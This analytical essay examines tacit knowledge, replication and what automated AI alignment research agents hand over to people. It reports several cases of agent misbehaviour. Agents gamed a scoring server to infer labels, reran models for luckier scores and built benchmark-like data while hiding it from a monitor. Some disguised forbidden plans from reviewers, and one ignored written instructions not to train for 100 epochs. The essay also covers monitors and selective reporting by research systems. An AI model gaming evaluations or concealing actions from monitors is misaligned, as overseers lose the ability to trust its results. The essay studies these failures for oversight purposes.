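A scientist whose result does not replicate can always say that the other team lacked the skill. Sometimes this is true, but it is hard to tell when. In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) define replication as independently repeating a study's method and getting the same results, but they point out that it is hard to say what counts as repeating the method or as the same result.

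Collins calls the worst form of this difficulty the experimenters' regress. To find out whether gravitational waves of a certain strength reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. A good detector is one that gives the right answer, but physicists don't know the right answer until they have a good detector. The laser builders escaped the regress because a working laser was easy to recognise. According to the lecture notes *Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*, physicists in the 1970s who negotiated over what made a detector experiment competent were really negotiating over the properties of gravitational waves.

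Tacit knowledge makes the regress harder to escape. If nobody can list what a skill consists of, a team that fails to replicate a result can't prove its competence by showing that it followed every step. The only proof of skill is a successful result, so every failure looks like clumsiness. A false finding can then survive any number of failed replications. Critics can also reverse the argument and blame a positive result on the incompetence of the people who got it.

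Something close to this happened in the cancer project. The team wanted to repeat a test of a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, but could not get all of the original cell lines. Before the experiment, the peer reviewers did not object to using other lines from the same disease. After the repeat failed to find a statistically significant effect, reviewers stressed that the different cell lines might be the reason. They also questioned the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original. They wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive", but the team disagreed. The reviewers could still be right about the cell lines, which Errington and colleagues accept as a possible explanation that needs testing.

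Collins and Evans hold in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that when results conflict in novel research, the only way to decide between them is to judge the experimenters' competence. Once enough scientists agree, they settle at the same time which theory is correct, which experiments to rely on and who has the necessary skill.

"Only" seems too strong. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, has argued that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known size. Collins replies that this assumes the artificial signal is sufficiently like the real one. Scientists can also agree on a fair test beforehand, as the cancer project did. Reviewers can still change their minds afterward, but the change will be visible. Sometimes scientists can also test the excuse. If a replication failed for lack of expertise, the effect should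 return once experts have corrected the protocol, and in *Many Labs 5* it mostly did not.

Alignment research by AI agents could run into the same regress. If a team cannot repeat an agent's result, someone who believes the result can say that the agent had a feel for the training data that the team lacks. If the dispute is over a deception test itself, one way to calibrate the test would be to train a model to tell a known lie and check that the test catches it. But Collins's answer to Franklin applies here too, because a lie planted by researchers may not resemble one that a model learned by itself.

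### Is tacit knowledge really shared?

Explanations that appeal to tacit knowledge often assume that members of a laboratory or discipline share it. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, attacked this assumption in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). Observers see only what people do, and two people may act alike because each has formed their own habits through different experiences and corrections. Their similar behaviour therefore doesn't show that they share the same tacit knowledge. Anyone who claims that they do must also explain how a learner could acquire the same knowledge as the teacher from the teacher's outward behaviour alone. Turner thinks that individual habits and feedback explain everything that needs explaining.

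Collins's reply depends on what he calls collective tacit knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle depends on the rider's own body and brain, but riding in traffic also depends on conventions that vary between countries and change over time. A rider can keep up with these conventions only by living among people who follow them. Collins therefore argues that the knowledge belongs to the society and individuals draw on it. Collins and Evans say scientists need this kind of knowledge to judge one another's skill and trustworthiness.

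The traffic example shows that people need contact to keep their habits consistent with each other's, but not that they all have the same tacit knowledge, so it doesn't refute Turner's point. Pinch also asks whether some of Collins's examples support the conclusions he draws from them.

The dispute makes little difference to the laser builders, since their lasers worked either way. It matters more for the idea of passing an AI agent's tacit knowledge to a person. If Turner is right, a researcher who learns to predict the agent's choices has developed a separate skill rather than received the agent's. The two skills have led to the same answers so far, but they might lead to different ones on an unfamiliar problem.

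### AI agents working from published papers

An AI agent can try to replicate a paper's results without help from its authors, so agents are a useful test of how much papers leave out. If the agent succeeds, the text was enough for a reader with the agent's general training. Failure is harder to interpret because the fault could be in the paper or the agent.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had agents repeat 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code and graded them on 8,316 requirements. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, human researchers at doctoral level reached 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. But the agents had more than the text to work from, because Starace and colleagues had asked the original authors for clarifications, much as in the cancer project, and gave these to the agents.

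By August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, had reported PaperBench scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. These scores come from a lighter version of the test, in which a model grades the code without anyone running it. They are not comparable with the earlier 21%, and Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two versions. The new scores suggest that current agents, given the clarifications, can turn nearly everything in these papers into code that looks right.

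*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result, within a set tolerance, from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best success rate was 41% where code, data and a trained model were available, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so these rates are not the limits of current AI.

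The fall from 41% to 15% is at best a rough measure of how much is in the code but not in the paper, because the groups consist of different papers, and those without code may be harder in other ways. Many failures also had little to do with missing information. Even with everything available, the best agent failed on 59% of papers. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. In successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a method checked the new part against a published figure before spending computing time on it.

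Some of the gaps were real. For seven papers, the files released with the model gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper, and Salunkhe and colleagues could tell how much computing the experiment needed from only 20 of the 100 papers. But people can often work around gaps like these. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, published in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

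Agents can learn to fill gaps too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery". They removed one results figure at a time from well-known papers and gave agents an hour to recreate the experiment behind it, at a smaller scale if necessary. They then trained Faraday, a fairly small model that used a larger coding model as a tool, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training, by an average of 6% and 8% respectively. Training added no information to the papers, so the improvement had to come from how Faraday used them. Part of this was better scientific habits. For example, Faraday implemented the mechanism a paper described when other agents wrote the expected output into the code. An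 AI judge gave the scores, although human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge did.

Agents find it harder to show that their results support a paper's claim than to produce those results. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics and computational chemistry, each using its field's specialist software. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 14% of them. It averaged 73% for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but 53% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In one task, on a component that couples light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation. A specialist had completed every task beforehand, so the paper and the instructions were enough for someone with the right background. The agents lacked at least some of that background,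 and a longer paper might not have supplied it.

Different teams can also reach different conclusions from the same paper. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check claims from 2,226 papers at ICML, another machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that the teams fully reproduced 266 papers, but that independent teams got conflicting results for 242. The teams had kept logs that others could audit, so nobody had to settle these conflicts by deciding which team was more skilful. When the organisers rechecked the claimed refutations, some turned out to be wrong.

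## What do AI alignment researchers hand over today?

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 show what AARs hand over in practice. In both, the agents worked for days with little help, and people then had to decide which results to believe and reuse. These people received the agents' code, findings and scores, and in the later experiment also a short paper on every method.

### Nine agents and one score

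In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion.

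The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the best possible accuracy that the student closes. The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. To illustrate with invented accuracies, if the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6% right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4%.

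Each agent worked in an isolated workspace, posted findings to a shared forum, uploaded code to a shared store, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. Each started with a different vague hint, such as a suggestion to reweight the training data. Without the hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, according to Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

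The agents could submit as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test data, and some cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it used that answer and ignored the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. They were able to catch and disqualify the entries because they had the agents' methods as well as their scores, and a PGR alone doesn't show whether the student learned anything from its teacher.

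Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the best methods from the chat task also worked in mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

### Adapting a method to a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. According to the full report, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method. The full report describes no production trial of the top method, but someone who read only the shorter account would conclude that it had failed one.

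The method corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and measures how strongly the model favors each reply. It estimates how often the teacher mislabels each kind of example, and combines this error rate with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule.

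For example, suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and labels reply A as better. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better, the combined probability is (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37%, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives A a 48% chance, the combined probability is about 68% and the label stays A. With a teacher this accurate, the method changes a label only when the strong model gives the labeled reply less than a 30% chance of being better.

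Wen and colleagues explain the result on the production data by saying that the strong model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Anyone who understood the method could have checked this beforehand by measuring the leanings on a sample of the data, without training anything. The failure in coding had a similar cause. The method that failed there relied on the strong model's answers before training, and the team's own baseline tests had shown that those answers were much worse in coding than in mathematics.

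Someone who knew why the methods worked would therefore probably have predicted both failures, or at least known what to measure. But it is easy to explain a failure afterwards, and nobody has confirmed this explanation for the production trial. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they questioned the model, because they only had it choose between A and B in a single word. No tacit knowledge was missing, since the explanation takes a few sentences and the people who ran the trial had the method in front of them. One more line in the method, stating the condition it depends on, would have helped.

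*AReaL-RSI* (2026), a system for sharing findings between research agents, has a place for such a line. Each record lists separately what the agent observed, how it interprets the observation, the conditions it tested and what remains uncertain, with links to the evidence. For the label-correction method, the observation would be the PGR of 0.78, and the interpretation would be that the strong model's leanings correct the teacher's mistakes. The conditions would be two small models and one kind of chat data. It would remain uncertain whether other models' leanings are as informative.

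### Ten alignment failures

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues gave AARs a wider range of problems by having them train models to avoid ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

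Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so one that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, instead of the 40% an ordinary average would give. This makes it hard to win by exploiting one benchmark. In a separate run that used only a benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but closed only 2% on another and widened it by 12% on a third.

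The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of these top methods did well in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and a judge grades the worst of it.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 search for a method directly on an early version of a production model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of carrying over a recipe from a small model. This early version was somewhat stronger than Sonnet 5 and had missed most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. If agents can repeat the search wherever people need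 a method, it matters less whether anyone understands why an earlier method worked on a different model. But the search requires a score that people trust and a model that is practical to retrain 50 times.

### Mini-papers, code and memory files

Because nobody could rerun so many methods, Chen and colleagues designed the handoff in advance. Before training, an agent writes a short "mini-paper" that gives the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system freezes the text and reuses it word for word after the method is scored, so the agent cannot invent a rationale to fit the outcome. An AI monitor compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way, or if the mini-paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce the run. Its approval applies only to the exact code it checked.

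The score and a copy of the code then go to a forum that all five agents can read, and a leaderboard ranks the methods. Every attempt begins in a fresh session, so an agent knows about its earlier attempts only from a memory file that records what it tried and how it scored. The agents hand work over to themselves and to each other in writing many times in a run, and still make progress. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard on the sycophancy problem, the best score after 150 methods was 17.1%, compared with 23.3% with both in place. But they ran each condition in this comparison only once, and repeated runs of the same condition have differed by more than this 6.2-point gap.

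The agent writes the mini-paper before training, so the paper cannot include anything learned from the run. It may also give reasons for only some of its choices. Chen and colleagues reproduce two mini-papers on deception, one by a human researcher and one by an AAR. The core idea in both is to train the model to answer under pressure as it does when someone asks plainly. The human author marks which choices are guesses, for example by describing the settings as starting values to tune. The author also justifies a plain training objective by citing published cases where the main alternative moved a model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

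The AAR's mini-paper clearly explains its main technique, which is to pair prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. It also specifies 16 capital cities, 10 chemical symbols and double weight for some examples, but doesn't indicate whether the result depends on any of these. It warns that a simpler method would teach the model to ignore harmless instructions too, but doesn't show whether the agent saw this happen in an earlier run or only reasoned that it would. A researcher would give the warning more weight if the agent had seen it happen.

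### Comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to write an idea. The team then implemented each idea and ran the training three times from different random starts. On all seven failures, the best AAR method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

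The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. This was a serious handicap, because the geometric mean gives a first attempt zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The human baseline also involved a handoff, because someone else had to implement each idea from its written description, without the author there to adjust it. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect what the description left out. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

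Anthropic's announcement compares the agents' average result on deception, 85% of the gap, with an average of 20% for six human proposals. The agents' results are the winners of long searches, while the human proposals are typical first attempts. When the announcement compares the best method on each side, the agents' lead is much smaller, at 20%.

Chen and colleagues next tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 runs from one human idea each, told the agents to implement it faithfully before trying anything else, and compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), the team also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

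In April, by contrast, different starting hints had helped a good deal. Those hints were deliberately vague. The August agents began by surveying the literature, which may already have contained most of what the human ideas offered. The August result therefore shows that a written idea added little for agents that had read the literature. The agents received only text, so the result leaves open whether working alongside an experienced researcher would help.

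### The best of 150 attempts

A reader who sees only the winning method doesn't know how many methods were tried, a number that is easy to report. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that all really close 40% of the gap, and each measured score includes random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 48% even though it is no better than the rest.

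| Methods tried | Average lead of the best through luck alone | Likely true figure behind a reported 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 48% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 43% |
| 50 | 6.7 points | 41% |
| 150 | 7.9 points | 40% |

A reader who knows that there were 150 attempts, and how noisy the scores are, can subtract about 8 points from the 48%. Without those two facts, the reader can't tell which row of the table applies, even if they know everything else about the winning method, including why the agent expected it to work.

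Real methods differ in quality, so subtracting 8 points can be too much. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 3, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7. The best of 150 then leads the average by about 18 points. Noise accounts for 3²/(6² + 3²) of that lead, or a fifth, so the right correction is less than 4 points. To work this out, a reader needs the spread of all the scores as well as their number, and a full leaderboard provides both.

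Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winners' scores are inflated, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An error of 8 points would matter for the agents' lead over the best human idea on deception, but not for a gap between 85% and 20%. Some agents exploited the noise on purpose. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the record leaves out these repeats, anyone using it will undercount the scored attempts and correct too little for the inflation.

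The surest remedy is to test the winner again on something that was not used to choose it. Here, that test was the Petri audit, in which lower scores are safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top thus brought little or no extra safety in the audit, perhaps because the winner's lead was partly luck or specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of two failures and leave the explanation open.

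Finished papers can hide this kind of selection. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the written paper. When deciding what to report, both systems favoured experiments with good test results, even if the training or validation results were weak. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers was 51% accurate at judging whether the research was flawed, about the same as chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

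### What the records contain

Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge are a way to check what the August record contains across its mini-papers, code, forum, scores and reasoning text.

Agents sometimes conceal what they know, though they have less reason to than people do. In ten of the cheating cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. The agents' reasoning text revealed this concealment, which a mini-paper written to mislead would not do. This safeguard depends on the text faithfully reflecting the agents' reasoning.

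There is also some mismatched salience, where writer and reader pay attention to different things. The monitor requires the details needed to reproduce a run, but a person deciding whether to use the method may care more about its side effects. Anthropic's announcement says the fixes work without degrading the models' capabilities, but according to an appendix to the full report, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because its 200 test prompts were too few to reliably detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

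Ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing, is less of a problem when the recipient can run the code. The nearest equivalent is a sense of what the model's answers look like, which the agents themselves partly lacked. To prevent cheating, the evaluator returned only overall scores and never showed them a benchmark question. An agent could therefore raise its score on deception without seeing how its model lied on the test. People who want to criticise the result have to read the answers themselves.

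The code still contains details whose importance nobody has recognised, but finding them takes further experiments. Chen and colleagues ran some for sycophancy by repeating the search with certain tools forbidden. Agents that could use any data but only the plainest form of training closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to imitate a better-behaved version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. The training objective therefore mattered much more than the data, at least in this case. The team found part of the reason for the agents' success without asking them, but this took three more searches of at least 150 methods each.

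### Publishing failed attempts

AARs log their failures by default, so later researchers and agents could avoid repeating them. This could save a lot of money, since *The Last Human-Written Paper* finds that failed runs accounted for 90% of the cost of 24,008 agent runs on a set of machine-learning tasks.

The paper proposes publishing research as a package of files instead of an article. The package contains the claims, code, raw results and a branching history of the work, which records the idea behind each dead end, how it failed and the lesson. A background program compiles the history from conversations between researchers and their agents, and labels each entry by whether the person or the AI proposed it.

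In the paper's tests, the readers were AI agents, not people. Agents with the package correctly answered 81.4% of questions about past failures, compared with 15.7% for agents with an ordinary write-up and code. This shows that agents could find the information in the package, but the ordinary write-up contained almost none of it. Agents with the package also reproduced more results from 15 papers (64.4% against 57.4%). However, the packages drew on the expert grading rubrics for those papers, which the other agents did not have, so the gain may come from the extra details rather than the history of failures.

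In the most relevant test, agents tried to improve on an existing solution to each of five programming and training tasks. On all five, the agent with the record of failures made a useful first move sooner. On one task, it had a good idea after 9 minutes that took the other agent six and a half hours. It finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of those two, it kept to a design recommended in the record, while the agent without the record found a better design that wasn't in it. The record helped an older, weaker model on both of the tasks where the newer one finished behind. These were mostly single runs, but they suggest that a list of failures saves time and can also narrow the search.

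Other proposals deal with how to store failures and make agents use them. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a research history modelled on the version-control software that programmers use. Corrections cannot overwrite earlier entries, so failed and cancelled experiments remain visible. The paper tests whether the system detects damaged records, not whether research improves. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), one agent classifies each failure and adds it to a shared bank. Before the next experiment, another agent must accept or reject each entry and give a reason.

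Such a rule may be necessary, because agents do not always follow what they have written. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose instructions warned against training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because earlier tests had failed. The system still tried it at least six times. The paper attributes this partly to the agent's tendency to reason that circumstances had changed.

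A lesson sometimes differs from the evidence behind it, so it needs that evidence attached. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compared memories built from successful and failed runs on two sets of simulated tasks. Agents did better with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and best with both. But memory did the most harm when agents had only the lessons from failures, without the evidence behind them, with a regression rate of just over 9% on both sets.

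### Finding what matters in a complete record

People have a harder time with long records than agents do. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for tasks lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them often or always felt overwhelmed by the volume of output, and all had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. Two described errors that were in the record but had been hard to spot. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. The other found that a single wrong line of code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

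Suh and colleagues then built a program that displays a run as a tree of the paths the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. They had 14 researchers review one finished run with it and another in an ordinary chat window. An average run contained 170 papers, experiments and other items, plus 22 postponed options and 6 rejected ones. The chat log contained the same abandoned paths, but the researchers often could not find them. They gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. Eight of them treated the abandoned paths as ideas for their next experiment.

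These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the study did not test whether they found more errors or made better decisions. For harder questions, such as whether the findings addressed the research goal, some of the researchers found the two displays equally useful. The tree made the record easier to search, but the researchers still had to use their own scientific judgment.

Asking the agent for a summary helps only if the reader knows what to ask. Wen and colleagues noticed the same limitation among their agents, which did best when they could browse all the findings in their own workspace. With a search tool, the agents missed useful findings they would not have thought to look for, much as visitors to the laser laboratories learned only what they asked about. There is also no standard way to have software read the logs, which is why Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026)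 offer a procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Chen and colleagues' cheating monitor had to divide each log into pieces, summarise them and then summarise the summaries, and it could lose an important detail at each stage.

A complete log also lacks whatever is only in the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training). An AAR that resumes work from a memory file has the same weights as the agent that wrote the file, so it reads the file with the same habits, which a human reader lacks.

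These habits can be strong. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods AARs proposed used the same published technique, and on power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A log lists what the agent tried and perhaps what it rejected, but readers can't learn from it why other ideas never came up. Chen and colleagues saw the pattern only when they sorted all 1,601 mini-papers by method. They then ran two more searches in which an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning method for power seeking did far better in the Petri audit than the one from the ordinary search, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse than its ordinary counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model.

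## What is research taste, and do AI systems have it?

Nearly all of the AARs' methods against sycophancy used one published technique, which could reflect either good judgment or habit. Researchers have tested AI systems for research taste in three ways. Some compare a model's preferences with experts' preferences. Some check whether it can predict which of two ideas will work better. Others measure how much experimenting it needs to reach a good result on a given problem.

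A model can do well by one standard of research taste and badly by another. Suppose a safety team must choose between improving a training method against deception and building a better test of deception. Experts may agree that the test matters more, but no quick experiment could show that they are right. Once the team has chosen the training method and a way to score it, even a model with poor first guesses can make progress by trying them in quick experiments and dropping the failures. Experts can also agree with one another and be wrong about what will work.

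### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair of proposals, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart.

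Researchers from outside that conversation preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, about what guessing would give. The 77% comes from comparing scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement in pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs. Both figures cover only pairs chosen because someone had a clear preference. Across all the original judgments, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time.

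Some of the models' errors arose because they tended to favour the proposal that more closely answered its question, although they had been instructed not to concentrate on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions but on only 31% of pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

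The models also weighed the proposals' merits differently from the researchers. Fable 5's choices correlated strongly with its own ratings of the proposals' importance (0.75), while the researchers' choices correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that Fable 5 rated as more novel (0.36), but those novelty ratings had little to do with Fable 5's own choices (0.12). Fable 5 could partly recognise a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it little weight.

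Examples of the researchers' scores helped some models but not others. In their written justifications, the models often relied on crude rules, such as that a particular researcher marks down projects that use synthetic data.

In December 2025 the team also entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

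Another way to test agreement is to compare AI proposals with what a whole research community goes on to do. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with papers that appeared in 2026. On a measure of shared ideas, the human papers scored only 11% to 14% against one another. The AI proposals overlapped with the human papers about 18% as much on average, and about 26% as much on a similar measure of shared citations. The proposals shared problems and motivations with the human papers much more often than they shared concrete methods and research plans.

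Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper. This suggests that those proposals were not simply original. The comparison favours people in one respect, since someone writing in August 2026 could build on work from that spring, which the agents could not see.

### Can researchers talk each other into better taste?

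In the safety study, researchers' preferences matched those of researchers outside the conversation in 53% of all judgments before discussion and in 68% of strongly confident judgments after it. Because the two figures cover different sets of judgments, the rise alone doesn't show that taste can pass between people in conversation. The table separates the effect of discussion from the effect of confidence.

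| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose by nine points among strongly confident judgments, but each figure is based on about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, it came from what the researchers told each other, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%. It would also suggest that discussion mainly helped researchers know when to trust their own judgment, since their less confident judgments did not improve.

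Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause. About 37% arose because someone had misread the proposal, because the text or the question was unclear, or because one researcher did not know about earlier work. A short conversation can resolve these without changing anyone's taste. Another 44% were much closer to differences in taste, because the researchers expected different results from a technique or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently.

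In one case, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model. One favoured it because it was a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

These two researchers could say what they valued, but they still valued different things afterward. People who receive an agent's full reasons for a choice might likewise understand the choice and still reject it. However, the study provides little evidence about longer contact, because each pair had only an hour to discuss five questions, whereas the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours in the laboratory with their visitor in a single week.

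### Predicting which ideas will work

A prediction can be checked against results, unlike a preference. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results. (Wen later led Anthropic's April experiment with AARs.) GPT-4.1 had to predict which idea had won on more benchmarks, and was right about 52% of the time. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs after being trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching older papers.

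Experts did surprisingly badly on 45 pairs about language models. The majority vote of five researchers picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin, while the trained system picked it in 29 (64.4%). The researchers didn't agree with each other much either. Each one matched the group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's toss counts towards it.

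The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) involving unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the 77%.

If experts can't tell which of two published methods performed better, their agreement about safety proposals may not show which proposals would succeed. The cases differ, though, because ideas that reach a conference paper have already passed several rounds of selection, so the remaining differences may be unusually hard to see. The researchers judging safety proposals were also considering how much a success would matter.

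Agents are not clearly better at judging their own ideas. Kanke had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, forecast the results and rank the experiments. Other agents then tried to run all of them. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, so the models often proposed experiments worth running. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the first experiment each agent had written down.

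Kanke also gave a fresh copy of each model only the original paper and the written plans for the experiments. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the agent that had done the reading, searched the literature and designed the experiments. So at this early stage, the agents had apparently learned little that would help their forecasts and wasn't already in their plans. But the fresh copy had the same weights as the agent, so the test doesn't show how well a person would have done with the same plans.

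### Learning the verdicts of reviewers

Two other studies used the decisions of reviewers and journals as their standard, so they measured something closer to agreement with those decisions than to prediction of results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 machine-learning papers back into proposals by removing the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis, and compared the answers with the original reviewers' soundness scores.

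On average, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but they also recognised only 36% of the good ones, down from 92%. The average of their success rates on weak and good proposals was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The strict instructions made the models reject more proposals but did not make them better at telling weak proposals from good ones.

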